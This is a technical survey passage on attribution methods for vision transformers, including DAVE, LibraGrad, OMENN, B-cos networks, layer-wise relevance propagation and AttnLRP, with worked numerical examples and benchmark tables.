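*FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) uses the positive part of attention times gradient, gives more weight to heads with larger gradients, and adds up only the later layers. It chooses the first layer to include by maximizing a faithfulness score, such as the deletion score, on validation images. As described in the paper, the method uses the gradient of the training loss, which falls as the class becomes more probable. The positive part would then be evidence against the class, so the code presumably reverses the sign or uses the gradient of the logit.

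FocusViT was tested on a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on five smaller datasets, using faithfulness correlation, which measures whether removing pixels with a larger total score changes the output more. It scored highest on all five, but its values were between 0.03 and 0.16, where 1 would be perfect. On flowers it was barely ahead of relevance propagation (0.0350 against 0.0323). The comparison did not include LeGrad, which is probably the most similar method.

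*Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* (Šula, Lukasiewicz and Menzat, 2026) corrects TransMM using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each token as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary. The dictionary here has 49,152 features. For each patch, the method multiplies each feature's activation by the gradient of the class score in that feature's direction, then adds up the products. It increases attention to patches with high totals in TransMM's matrices and reduces it for patches with low totals. It does this in three layers, before TransMM multiplies the matrices together. One feature, for example, responds to watermarks and printed text and often lowers the scores of those patches.

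Šula reports gains over TransMM on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and ImageNet, with faithfulness correlation rising by 9.7 to 43.0%. The largest gain was on the X-rays, from 0.309 to 0.442 according to the project page, *Feature-Gradient Attribution* (2025). (These values are far above those for FocusViT, but the models and data differ, so they do not rank the two methods.)

How much the dictionary itself contributes is less clear. With $g_t$ for the gradient at token $t$, $f_{t,k}$ for the activation of feature $k$ and $D_k$ for its direction, the total is

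$$\sum_k (g_t^\top D_k)\,f_{t,k}=g_t^\top\hat x_t,$$

where $\hat x_t$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the token. This is Input×Gradient applied to a token instead of to pixels, except that it leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In most of the ImageNet layers the autoencoder captures about 98% of the variance. The features do make it possible to look up why a patch lost its score, which a plain product of gradient and token does not.

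### Resolution and dependence on one image

For a ViT-B/16, all of these methods produce a 14×14 grid of scores, so no map can separate a cat's whiskers from the wall behind them if both fall in the same patch. The ImageNet experiments on gating used patches of 32×32 pixels, which gives a 7×7 grid. Interpolation smooths the borders between patches but adds no information about the model. Finer detail requires carrying the calculation back to the pixels, as DAVE and the relevance method AttnLRP do.

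Outlier tokens can also distort the maps from these methods. LeGrad, BiCAM and FocusViT add up scores by token position, so they may attribute content from elsewhere in the image to an outlier's patch. Rollout and the methods of Chefer and colleagues trace content back through the earlier layers, but they assume that tokens mix in proportion to the attention weights or weighted versions of them.

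Each of these maps is computed from a single image, without averaging over inputs. Su and Luo list sensitivity to gradient noise as a limitation of BiCAM, and the other gradient-based methods presumably share it. It would be easy to shift copies of the image, realign the resulting maps and average them, and the average could then vary in steps finer than 16 pixels. At LeGrad's speed, 50 copies would take about half a second.

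## Separating the effective transformation from its variation

Like the input gradient, DAVE computes scores for pixels, but it discards part of the gradient first. A small change to a pixel passes through the matrices that the model applies to the image. It also alters those matrices slightly, because the attention weights, normalization statistics and gates depend on the image. The gradient adds these two effects, and Wróbel and colleagues keep only the first.

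### The product rule for one layer

They write each layer as

$$F(X)=L(X)(X)+B,$$

where $X$ is the matrix of tokens, $L(X)$ is a linear map that depends on $X$, and $B$ is a constant bias. $X$ appears twice because the layer uses it to form the map and then applies the map to it. For a single number the layer is $F(x)=\ell(x)\,x+b$, and the product rule gives $F'(x)=\ell(x)+\ell'(x)\,x$. The same rule holds for matrices. If the input changes by a small amount $H$, the output changes by

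$$D_XF(H)=\underbrace{L(X)(H)}_{\text{effective transformation}}+\underbrace{\big(D_XL(H)\big)(X)}_{\text{operator variation}}.$$

The first term is the change in the output when the map is held fixed, and the second is the change caused by the map changing.

Wróbel and colleagues drop the second term, the operator variation $\ell'(x)\,x$, because it can turn tiny fluctuations in the effective weight into large ones in the gradient. For example, a layer with the gate $\ell(x)=1+0.01\sin(100x)$ has an effective weight that stays between 0.99 and 1.01. But the gate's derivative is $\cos(100x)$, so near $x=2$ the operator variation can swing from −2 to 2 when $x$ moves by about 0.03, and the gradient ranges from about −1 to 3.

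### How the parts of a vision transformer fit

Two forms of the map $L$ cover the whole model:

$$\text{(I)}\quad L(X)(X)=W_t(X)\,X\,W_d,\qquad\qquad \text{(II)}\quad L(X)(X)=\Phi(X)\odot X.$$

In form I, $W_t(X)$ depends on the image and mixes or rescales whole tokens, while $W_d$ is a fixed matrix that acts on the entries within each token. In form II, an image-dependent gate multiplies each entry separately.

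| Part | Form | Depends on the image | Fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear layer | I | nothing ($W_t$ is the identity) | the weight matrix |
| Attention head | I | the attention weights $A(X)$ | the value and output matrices |
| LayerNorm | I | one divided by each token's standard deviation | the subtraction of the mean |
| GELU | II | the gate $\Phi(x)$ for each entry | nothing |

LayerNorm's learned scale and shift count as a linear layer that follows the normalization. In multi-head attention, each head applies its own attention weights to its own slice of the features. A residual connection $F(X)=X+H(X)$ adds the identity, so its effective transformation is $I+L_H(X)$.

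For the whole network, the effective transformations multiply:

$$W(X)=W_n(X_{n-1})\cdots W_2(X_1)\,W_1(X_0).$$

The gradient also multiplies across layers, but each of its factors contains both terms. For two layers with effective transformations $L_1,L_2$ and variations $V_1,V_2$,

$$(L_2+V_2)(L_1+V_1)=L_2L_1+L_2V_1+V_2L_1+V_2V_1.$$

DAVE keeps $L_2L_1$ and discards the other three products. ViT-B/16 has 49 steps whose maps depend on the image: two normalizations, one attention step and one GELU in each of its 12 blocks, plus a final normalization. Across the whole network, "operator variation" therefore means everything in the gradient except a single product.

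### Detaching

Nobody could multiply these matrices out directly. A matrix linking all the token entries before a layer of ViT-B/16 to all those after it would have 151,296², or about 23 billion, entries. But the attribution map needs only one row of the product, the row for the chosen logit, and backpropagation computes such a row without building the matrices. The algorithm requires a small change to the forward pass:

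1. Before each layer, copy the layer's input $x_i$ to a variable $c_i$ and detach the copy, so that the backward pass treats it as a constant.
2. Compute the attention weights, standard deviations and gates from $c_i$, and everything else from $x_i$. The two variables hold the same numbers, so the logits stay the same.
3. Backpropagate from the chosen logit to the pixels. No derivative flows through the detached copies, so the result is the effective transformation's row for that logit.

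Multiplying this row by the pixel values gives a map in the form of Input×Gradient. Computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass, about the same as an ordinary gradient, but DAVE repeats the procedure for each of its altered copies of the image.

### Three layers worked by hand

At $x=1$ GELU's gate $\Phi(x)$ is 0.841, and so is its output. The derivative is

$$\Phi(1)+1\cdot\varphi(1)=0.841+0.242=1.083,$$

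where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal. The effective weight is 0.841 and the operator variation is 0.242. Geometrically, the gradient is the slope of the tangent $1.083x-0.242$, while the effective weight is the slope of the straight line $0.841x$ from the origin. Both lines pass through the point $(1,\,0.841)$. The tangent is better at predicting small changes: at $x=1.1$ GELU gives 0.951, the tangent 0.950 and the other line 0.925. But the line through the origin accounts for the output without a leftover constant.

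The two slopes can differ much more. *OMENN* (Wróbel, Janusz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method with the same first author, gives the example of $x=-0.75$. GELU returns −0.17 there, but the curve is at its lowest point, so the gradient is practically zero, and so is the input's Input×Gradient score. The effective weight is a little over 0.22, and multiplying it by −0.75 recovers the output of −0.17.

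For LayerNorm, take a token with the two entries $(3,1)$. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the output is $(1,-1)$. If the first entry rises to 3.1, the mean becomes 2.05 and the standard deviation 1.05, and the output is again $(1,-1)$. All the derivatives are zero. Holding the standard deviation at 1 instead gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},$$

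so the effective transformation reproduces the output.

A token with two entries is an extreme case, because normalization removes everything except which entry is larger. With 768 entries the gradient is not zero, but the entries multiplied by their derivatives still sum to zero, because multiplying the whole token by any positive number leaves the normalized token unchanged (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that LayerNorm adds to the variance). ViT-B/16 normalizes the class token just before the final linear layer, so the token's Input×Gradient scores just before that normalization sum to zero for every image and class, if we ignore the constant.

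The last example is attention over two tokens. Each token is a single number, used as both its softmax score and its value. With tokens $(3,1)$, the attention weights are $(0.881,\,0.119)$ and the output is $0.881\times3+0.119\times1=2.762$. The last column of the table gives the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by its token.

| | First token | Second token | Sum after multiplying by the tokens |
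| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1.091 | −0.091 | 3.182 |
| Effective transformation | 0.881 | 0.119 | 2.762 |
| Operator variation | 0.210 | −0.210 | 0.420 |

The effective transformation accounts for the output exactly, while the gradient overshoots it by 15 percent. The two also give the second token's contribution opposite signs.

### Does the second token help or hurt?

Raising the second token from 1 to 1.1 lowers the output to 2.753, as the gradient predicts. The token adds its own value to the sum, but it lowers the output more by taking attention weight from the first token, whose value is larger. The gradient's sign also holds for larger changes. Setting the second token to zero raises the output to 2.858, and excluding it from the softmax raises it to 3. The effective transformation therefore gives the wrong sign for the effect of removing the second token.

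The positive score is still correct as a measure of the second token's contribution to the output, rather than of the output's sensitivity to that token. The layer computed a weighted sum, and 0.119 of the 2.762 came from the second token. Wróbel and colleagues say they want to explain the transformation behind a prediction, not its sensitivity to infinitesimal changes. An attribution map of this kind divides the output among its sources, so the scores should add up to the output.

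Directing attention is a large part of what a transformer does, but the effective transformation can miss a token's influence on it. Suppose two tokens both have an attention score of 3, but the first has the value 3 and the second the value 0. The output is 1.5, and the effective transformation attributes all of it to the first token, even though removing the second would double the output. In a real model, background tokens that draw attention away from the object could have this effect, and the map would give them no negative score for it. Wróbel and colleagues later average over altered copies of the image to bring back the stable part of the variation. This can't restore the effect either, because the attention weights differ between copies but are always positive.

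The gradient does not reliably detect such effects either. If the distracting token has a score of 10, and the first token has a score of 0 and a value of 3, the output is almost zero. Removing the distractor would raise the output to 3, but the softmax has saturated, so all the derivatives that pass through it are close to zero. Removing the token in an experiment would reveal the effect in both cases.

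A more basic objection is that a function does not determine its own effective transformation, because someone has to choose which quantities to hold fixed. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, holding $x_1$ constant gives the scores $(0,1)$ and holding $x_2$ constant gives $(1,0)$. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get different maps. This violates Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's axiom of implementation invariance, which the gradient satisfies. In attention, GELU and LayerNorm, one factor looks much more like a coefficient than the other, and the methods discussed below all detach the same one. The choice is therefore a sensible convention, but it isn't mathematically necessary.

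Wróbel and colleagues support dropping operator variation mainly with visual evidence. Their ICML slides compare DAVE's maps for a giant panda, a monarch butterfly and an airliner with versions that keep the term. LibraGrad, discussed below, provides quantitative evidence.

### Biases and OMENN

The effective transformation accounts exactly for a layer's output only if the layer has no bias. For the whole network,

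$$f(x)=W_n\cdots W_1\,x+\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_n\cdots W_{i+1}\,b_i ,$$

and DAVE's map contains only the first part. The second part can be large. Take a single neuron $\mathrm{GELU}(2x-1)$ at $x=1$. Its input is $2-1=1$, so the gate is 0.841 and the output is 0.841. The effective weight of $x$ is $2\times0.841$, which gives $x$ a score of 1.683, twice the output. The bias contributes the missing −0.841.

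OMENN was designed to include the biases. It adds a fourth channel to the image, filled with ones, and turns each layer's bias into a weight on that channel. The network then has no separate constants, and a detached backward pass gives every pixel one score for its colours and another for its entry in the channel of ones. These scores sum to the logit. This restores completeness, but only by assigning constants to particular places in the image. The biases are the same for all images, so a pixel's share of them depends partly on how the method divides them.

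Wróbel, Janusz and colleagues tested OMENN on FunnyBirds, a benchmark of synthetic birds built from five parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. On a ViT-B/16, OMENN had the best overall score, just ahead of the relevance method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf. It did less well when they removed the parts it had marked as unimportant, because the prediction sometimes changed. They also measured faithfulness correlation on ImageNet, where OMENN scored 0.053, the plain gradient 0.032, Integrated Gradients 0.025 and Chefer and colleagues' method 0.022. All four are close to zero, and random maps scored −0.004.

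The maps they present are also less exact than the theory. They discard all negative scores, remove outliers and smooth the result with a mean filter, so the scores no longer sum to the logit.

### Networks built for a linear summary

Removing operator variation from a transformer doesn't guarantee a good attribution map. In networks that use ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the gates are constant almost everywhere. Operator variation is then zero, and the gradient is already the effective transformation, an exact linear summary of the network. But Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, note that people generally can't interpret such summaries intuitively and that the summaries tend to do poorly in quantitative tests.

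Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the network instead. They replaced each linear unit $w^\top x$ with

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\hat w^\top x\cdot\left|\cos(x,\hat w)\right|^{B-1},$$

where $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and $B$ is a number above 1. For the input $(3,4)$ and the weights $(1,0)$, a linear unit returns 3. The cosine is 0.6, so with $B=2$ the B-cos unit returns 1.8. An input of the same length that points exactly in the direction of the weights, $(5,0)$, gives the full 5. Training rewards large outputs for the correct class, which pushes the weights to line up with patterns that are typical of that class. The effective transformation then tends to look like the object.

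In their later paper, Böhle and colleagues extended the design to vision transformers. Attention needed little change, since it already multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on the input. They removed the biases from all layers, including the normalization layers, so that the contributions would sum to the logit. Position embeddings still prevent this in the transformer versions, but Böhle and colleagues found that they did not make the maps harder to interpret. They also gave each pixel six channels, the three colour values and one minus each value. A black pixel becomes $(0,0,0,1,1,1)$, so it can receive a nonzero score, unlike with Input×Gradient.

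Stronger alignment reduces accuracy somewhat. On CIFAR10, raising $B$ from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%, but the explanations located the relevant image much better. The best B-cos models exceeded 80% accuracy on ImageNet.

Retraining large models from scratch takes a lot of compute, so *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converts pretrained models by changing their layers and fine-tuning them. This took a fraction of the compute and often gave better accuracy than training B-cos models from scratch, but the method worked less well for vision transformers. *Align Once to Explain* (Maser, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) trains the converted model to reproduce the original's internal features on unlabelled images, instead of fine-tuning it with labels. The training objective compares the two models' final image representations and their tokens at one third, two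 thirds and the full depth of the network.

The table gives ImageNet accuracy for ViT-B/16 models with a linear classifier trained on their frozen features. SigLIP2 is trained on images with text, and DINOv3 is a recent successor to DINO.

| Original model | Original | Earlier B-cosification | *Align Once to Explain* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised ViT | 80.74% | 71.76% | 81.00% |
| SigLIP2 | 84.24% | 75.84% | 83.67% |
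| DINOv3 | 84.34% | 78.86% | 83.75% |

The alignment used about 15 million images, but for SigLIP2, one percent of them was enough to keep accuracy within roughly a point of the original's. A second version for DINOv3 has better depth estimation and matching between images, according to Hugging Face's *ALOE* page.

The resulting explanations apply to the converted model, and would explain the original only if both models reached their answers in the same way. Similar accuracy is weak evidence of that. Aligned internal features are somewhat better evidence, but the two models could still use different pixels. Deploying the converted model, where possible, avoids the problem. DAVE works on unmodified standard pretrained models. Wróbel and colleagues also applied it to B-cos transformers, where it improved on the built-in explanations in localization tests.

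### LibraGrad

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2025) derives nearly the same detached backward pass from the requirement of completeness. It calls a function FullGrad-complete if its output equals the sum of each input and bias multiplied by the output's derivative with respect to it. Convolutional networks with ReLU have this property, but transformers lose it because they multiply and divide input-dependent quantities by one another.

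If two functions are complete, the scores for their product sum to twice the output, as for $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$. The scores for their quotient sum to zero, as for $x_1/x_2$ at $(1,1)$, where the derivatives are $(1,-1)$. Mehri and colleagues prove that the sum of the scores for LayerNorm also approaches zero as the constant in its denominator shrinks to zero.

They repair the backward pass in two ways. When one factor of a product is strongly nonlinear, they prune its path by treating it as a constant. They do this for the attention weights, the gates of GELU and similar functions, and the denominator of LayerNorm. When both factors are complete, they keep both paths and multiply each by one half. The scores for $x_1x_2$ become $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which avoids an arbitrary choice between the two inputs. Some newer transformers need this second repair because they contain SwiGLU, a layer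 that multiplies the outputs of two parallel branches.

An ordinary ViT has no such layer, so Input×Gradient with LibraGrad's corrections equals the input multiplied by DAVE's effective transformation, before any averaging. The DAVE preprint does not cite LibraGrad or compare with it, but LibraGrad's experiments are the best available test of DAVE's first step alone.

Mehri and colleagues removed the highest-scoring parts of 1,000 ImageNet images step by step and measured how much accuracy the model lost, so a higher number is better. FullGrad+ in the table multiplies the tokens in every layer by their gradients, then sums the results and the bias contributions. TransMM is the simpler attention method by Chefer and colleagues. The averages cover seven models, most of them large, but TransMM's average excludes SigLIP, which has no class token.

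| Method | ViT-B | ViT-B with LibraGrad | Average | Average with LibraGrad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 26.5 | – | 25.4 | – |
| Input×Gradient | 34.4 | 38.6 | 30.7 | 45.1 |
| TransMM | 58.2 | 61.6 | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| FullGrad+ | 44.2 | 63.1 | 40.6 | 64.2 |

On ViT-B, replacing the gradient with the effective transformation improved Input×Gradient by only 4.2 points and left it far behind TransMM. The benefit was much larger for FullGrad+, which also collects scores from the deeper layers. So operator variation seems to do harm, but removing it is far from enough to produce a good map at the input. Most of DAVE's quality presumably comes from its later steps. The gain also varies a lot between models. Input×Gradient rose from 32.3 to 64.1 on EVA2-S but only from 33.9 to 40.5 on ViT-L.

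Nearly all the comparisons in Mehri and colleagues' tables favour LibraGrad, often by wide margins, but at least two contradict their description of the improvement as universal. On MURA, a set of X-ray images, LibraGrad lowered the score of Input×Gradient from 25.5 to 21.6. On BEiT2-L, it lowered the score of TokenTM, another attention method, from 39.6 to 38.3.

The completeness results matched the theory. Over 100 images per model, the gap between the sum of the scores and the output averaged 11.0 for FullGrad and 0.0 for FullGrad with LibraGrad. LibraGrad also raised FullGrad+'s score from 55.0 to 91.4 on the FunnyBirds test of whether the prediction stays the same when only the parts marked as important remain.

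To see which corrections matter, Mehri and colleagues switched them off one at a time in FullGrad+ on EVA2-S:

| Version of FullGrad+ | Score |
| --- | --- |
| All corrections | 71.7 |
| No correction for gated activations | 71.6 |
| No bias contributions | 71.5 |
| No correction for SwiGLU | 67.0 |
| No correction for attention | 65.2 |
| No correction for attention or LayerNorm | 61.2 |
| No correction for LayerNorm | 49.9 |
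| No corrections | 48.0 |

Correcting LayerNorm matters most by far. Correcting gated activations, such as GELU, hardly matters, which Mehri and colleagues attribute to the gates usually being almost fully open or closed. Correcting attention but not LayerNorm gave a worse score than correcting neither, so a partly detached backward pass can be worse than one with fewer corrections.

Leaving out the biases has little effect on FullGrad+, but it may matter more for DAVE. FullGrad+ scores the tokens in every layer, and those tokens already contain the biases of earlier layers. DAVE computes its map only at the pixels, so it can't include the biases this way.

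Detaching the attention weights improved the result by 6.5 points. This supports ignoring how tokens compete for attention, as DAVE does, even in a test that removes parts of the image, where one might have expected the gradient to have the advantage. But the test removes the highest-scoring parts first, so it mainly measures whether a method finds the strongest supporting evidence. It is a poor measure of how well a method handles tokens that lower the output by drawing attention away from others.

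## Relevance propagation through transformer layers

The detached backward pass in DAVE and LibraGrad is also a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP starts from the logit and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among that neuron's inputs, and so on down to the pixels. Researchers have extended LRP to transformers in two ways. Conservative propagation sends relevance only through the values that attention adds up, while AttnLRP also sends it through the softmax that sets the attention weights.

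### The basic rule

Suppose neuron $j$ computes $z_j=\sum_i a_iw_{ij}+b_j$ from inputs $a_i$, and has already received relevance $R_j$ from the layer above. LRP splits $R_j$ in proportion to what each input contributed to $z_j$, so input $i$ receives

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j .$$

Suppose a network has two inputs, $a=(2,1)$, two neurons, $z_1=a_1+2a_2=4$ and $z_2=3a_1-2a_2=4$, and the logit $z_1+\tfrac12z_2=6$. The neurons have relevance 4 and 2, which are their contributions to the logit. The first neuron received 2 from each input, so it passes 2 back to each. The second received 6 from the first input and −2 from the second, so it passes back $\tfrac64\times2=3$ and $-\tfrac24\times2=-1$. The inputs therefore have relevance 5 and 1. The total is 6 in every layer, as conservation requires.

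A bias absorbs relevance. If the first neuron had a bias of 1, the logit would be 7, but the inputs would still receive relevances of 5 and 1. Most implementations also add a small stabilizer $\varepsilon$ to the denominator because the ratios become huge when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and this stabilizer absorbs a little relevance too.

Several variants change how a neuron treats negative contributions. The γ rule multiplies positive weights by $1+\gamma$ before splitting. The αβ rule splits positive and negative contributions separately and scales the two parts by $\alpha$ and $-\beta$, with $\alpha-\beta=1$. For the second neuron above, which has relevance 2 to pass on, they give:

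| Rule | First input | Second input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 3 | −1 |
| γ rule, $\gamma=0.25$ | 2.73 | −0.73 |
| αβ rule, $\alpha=2,\ \beta=1$ | 4 | −2 |
| αβ rule, $\alpha=1,\ \beta=0$ | 2 | 0 |

Every row sums to 2, so conservation can't decide between them.

The rules also imply different references. A neuron without a bias can be written as $z=\sum_i w_i(a_i-r_i)$ for any reference point $r$ at which its output is zero. With $r=0$, the second neuron's value of 4 splits into 6 and −2, as in the basic rule. If $r$ is instead the closest point to $(2,1)$ where the neuron outputs zero, the split is proportional to the squared weights, 9 and 4, so the inputs get 2.77 and 1.23 and the second input now counts as support. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) summarizes work by Li and colleagues, who found that existing rules correspond to references that ignore either the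 model's weights or the sample's features, and that a reference which depends on the weights changes which evidence the map highlights. LRP therefore still depends on a choice of reference, made separately at every neuron, where users are unlikely to notice it.

### Why LayerNorm and softmax break conservation

Input×Gradient can itself be written as a propagation rule. With $R(x_i)=x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, the chain rule gives

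$$R(x_i)=x_i\sum_j\frac{R(y_j)}{y_j}\cdot\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

for a layer with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, used this form to check conservation one layer at a time, and found two places where it fails.

For LayerNorm without its learned scale and shift, they prove that

$$\sum_iR(x_i)=\frac{\eta}{\eta+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\,\sum_iR(y_i),$$

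where $\eta$ is the tiny constant that LayerNorm adds to the variance. If the variance is 1 and $\eta$ is $10^{-6}$, a millionth of the total survives. Residual connections carry some relevance around the normalization layers inside the blocks, but not around the final one.

In attention the total can grow or shrink. Let $x_i$ be the tokens that a head reads, $x'_j$ the tokens that ask for information, $q_{ij}$ the score of token $i$ for query $j$ before the softmax, and $y_j$ the output. If tokens and scores are centred around zero, then

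$$\sum_iR(x_i)+\sum_jR(x'_j)=\sum_jR(y_j)+2\sum_j\mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j},x)^\top\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

The covariance is taken over tokens, weighted by attention. It is rarely zero, because the scores are computed from the same tokens. When the tokens with high scores also push the logit up, Input×Gradient counts them once for their content and again for attracting attention. In the earlier example of attention over the tokens 3 and 1, this covariance is 0.42, exactly the amount by which the gradient overshot the output. (The factor of 2 drops out there, since each score was the token itself rather than a product of query and key.)

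The failure also occurs in trained models. Ali and colleagues found that the sums of Input×Gradient scores were almost anticorrelated with the output of a graph transformer that classifies handwritten digits.

### Conservative propagation

Their remedy holds the attention weights $p_{ij}$ and LayerNorm's denominator fixed and applies the basic rule to the linear layers that remain. For attention this gives

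$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}\,p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j),$$

and no relevance reaches the queries and keys. For LayerNorm, the rule distributes relevance through the subtraction of the mean, and the fixed denominator cancels. Nobody has to program either rule. Detaching the attention weights and the denominators and then computing Input×Gradient gives the same scores.

Ali and colleagues tested the two corrections separately on text classifiers and graph transformers. They started from an empty input, added the words or graph nodes with the highest scores first, and measured the average probability of the correct class, so higher is better. IMDB and SST-2 contain film reviews, BACE contains molecules, and the digits are MNIST images cut into irregular regions.

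| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | BACE | Digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TransMM | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.675 | 0.426 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
| Attention fixed | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
| LayerNorm fixed | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
| Both fixed | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.707 | 0.948 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from correcting LayerNorm, as in LibraGrad's ablation on images. Correcting attention alone slightly lowered the score on IMDB and BACE. None of these models classifies photographs. The closest task is digit classification, where plain Input×Gradient was already almost as good as the corrected version.

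GELU needs a correction too. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the usual LRP rule for activation functions, which passes relevance through unchanged, and notes that early implementations of conservative propagation omitted it. At $x=1$, an uncorrected GELU increases the relevance by 29% (a factor of $1.083/0.841$).

### DAVE's first step as relevance propagation

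Once every image-dependent quantity is detached, each layer of the network has the form $y_j=\sum_iM_{ji}x_i+b_j$ with constant $M$. Define $R(x_i)=x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ on this detached network. Then

$$R(x_i)=x_i\sum_jM_{ji}\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}=\sum_j\frac{M_{ji}x_i}{y_j}\,R(y_j),$$

as long as no $y_j$ is zero. This is the basic LRP rule with no stabilizer and with the bias counted in the denominator. At the output, both procedures start from the logit, since $f\cdot\partial f/\partial f=f$. They therefore agree in the layer below, then in the one below that, and finally at the pixels. A GELU with a detached gate also fits, because $x\,\Phi(x)\,\partial f/\partial y=y\,\partial f/\partial y$, which is the rule of passing relevance through unchanged.

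A stabilizer multiplies each neuron's relevance by $y_j/(y_j+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a neuron with the value 2 keeps 95% of its relevance and one with the value 0.1 keeps half, so the stabilizer damps paths through weakly active neurons. Some versions of LRP also leave the bias out of the denominator, so the inputs receive the bias's share of the relevance. Apart from these two differences, conservative propagation with the GELU rule gives the same map as DAVE's effective transformation multiplied by the image, before any averaging.

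Wróbel and colleagues arrived at the procedure from different prior work. They relate their implementation to B-cos networks and OMENN, and their preprint does not cite Ali and colleagues, although it compares DAVE with AttnLRP. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats conservative propagation and DAVE as a single approach to attention and LayerNorm. DAVE's addition to this family is averaging over altered copies of the image.

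### AttnLRP's rules

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, do not hold the attention weights fixed. Their method needs three rules.

The first covers bilinear products, in which both factors depend on the image. Attention computes $O_{tp}=\sum_kA_{tk}V_{kp}$, and each term $A_{tk}V_{kp}$ receives relevance in proportion to its size. The rule gives half to the attention weight and half to the value:

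$$R(A_{tk})=\frac12\sum_p\frac{A_{tk}V_{kp}}{O_{tp}}R(O_{tp}),\qquad R(V_{kp})=\frac12\sum_t\frac{A_{tk}V_{kp}}{O_{tp}}R(O_{tp}).$$

The product of queries and keys gets the same treatment.

The second rule takes relevance from the attention weights back to the scores $q_i$ that went into the softmax. It replaces the softmax with its first-order Taylor expansion. For weights $s_i$, the derivative of $s_j$ with respect to $q_i$ is $s_j(1-s_i)$ when $i=j$ and $-s_js_i$ otherwise, which leads to

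$$R(q_i)=q_i\Big(R(s_i)-s_i\sum_jR(s_j)\Big).$$

The third rule passes relevance through LayerNorm unchanged, entry by entry. Conservative propagation differs slightly because it also accounts for the mean. If LayerNorm turns the token $(3,1)$ into $(1,-1)$, and the outputs have relevance $(1,0)$, AttnLRP assigns the inputs relevance $(1,0)$, while conservative propagation assigns them $(1.5,-0.5)$.

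For attention over the tokens 3 and 1, whose output is 2.762, these rules give scores of 1.636 and −0.045. The negative score reflects the attention that the second token takes from the first, an effect that conservative propagation misses. But AttnLRP's scores sum to only 1.591, so 42% of the relevance is lost. This happens in the softmax, where the constant in the Taylor expansion absorbs most of the half that went to the attention weights. If one token had nearly all the attention, the derivatives of the softmax would be close to zero and almost all of that half would be lost.

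In this small example, AttnLRP's scores are half of Input×Gradient's. In a full network, the two sets of scores are not proportional, because AttnLRP treats LayerNorm differently and only some paths pass through products.

Another weakness of the equal split is that it depends on how the program groups a product. If the program computes $xyz$ as $(xy)z$, the factor $z$ gets half of the relevance and $x$ and $y$ get a quarter each, but if it computes $x(yz)$, then $x$ gets half. This matters in practice for linear attention, which has no softmax between its products, so software can group the product of queries, keys and values either way and get the same result.

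### Should relevance pass through the softmax?

The choice depends partly on the purpose of the analysis. A map that uses only the values shows where the information came from, given the model's attention pattern. AttnLRP is also meant to credit the tokens that shaped this pattern, but its scores no longer add up to the logit.

Achtibat and colleagues report better faithfulness than earlier methods on three language models and on vision transformers. In an ablation, Nishankar and colleagues found that propagating relevance through the softmax kept 0.29 of the total, while using the values alone kept 0.82. On ViT-B, the softmax version located objects better, but its conservation error was more than twice as large.

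*Playing the Network Backward* found the opposite for localization on ViT-B/16. The share of relevance inside the object's outline was 0.711 with values only and 0.624 with a full gradient through the attention block. This is limited evidence against AttnLRP, because a full gradient does not use AttnLRP's rules and the other settings had been chosen to maximize localization. LibraGrad's ablation also favoured detaching attention, but it too used the ordinary gradient as the alternative. The two results make a good case for detaching attention rather than differentiating through it. Whether AttnLRP's rules are better than either approach depends on the test.

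### Backward passes as a game

The 0.711 comes from a broader framework in *Playing the Network Backward*, which describes attribution as a game between two players who move from the output toward the pixels. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops or moves to one of the neuron's inputs, and moving along a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. A pixel's score is the weighted frequency with which the game reaches it on the first player's turn, minus the weighted frequency with which it does so on the opponent's turn.

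Optimal play reproduces the gradient of a ReLU network in one version of the game and the αβ rule in another, called the Routing Game. In attention layers, the players follow the model's attention weights and move only through the values.

Describing the rules this way suggests ways to change them. The most important setting is a temperature $\tau$, which raises each contribution to the power $1/\tau$. If two positive contributions to a neuron are 6 and 2, a player picks the first input 75% of the time at $\tau=1$, as in the αβ rule, and 94% of the time at $\tau=0.4$. Another setting reduces attention to tokens whose features vary a lot when noise is added to the image. It applies only in the backward pass, so the prediction stays the same.

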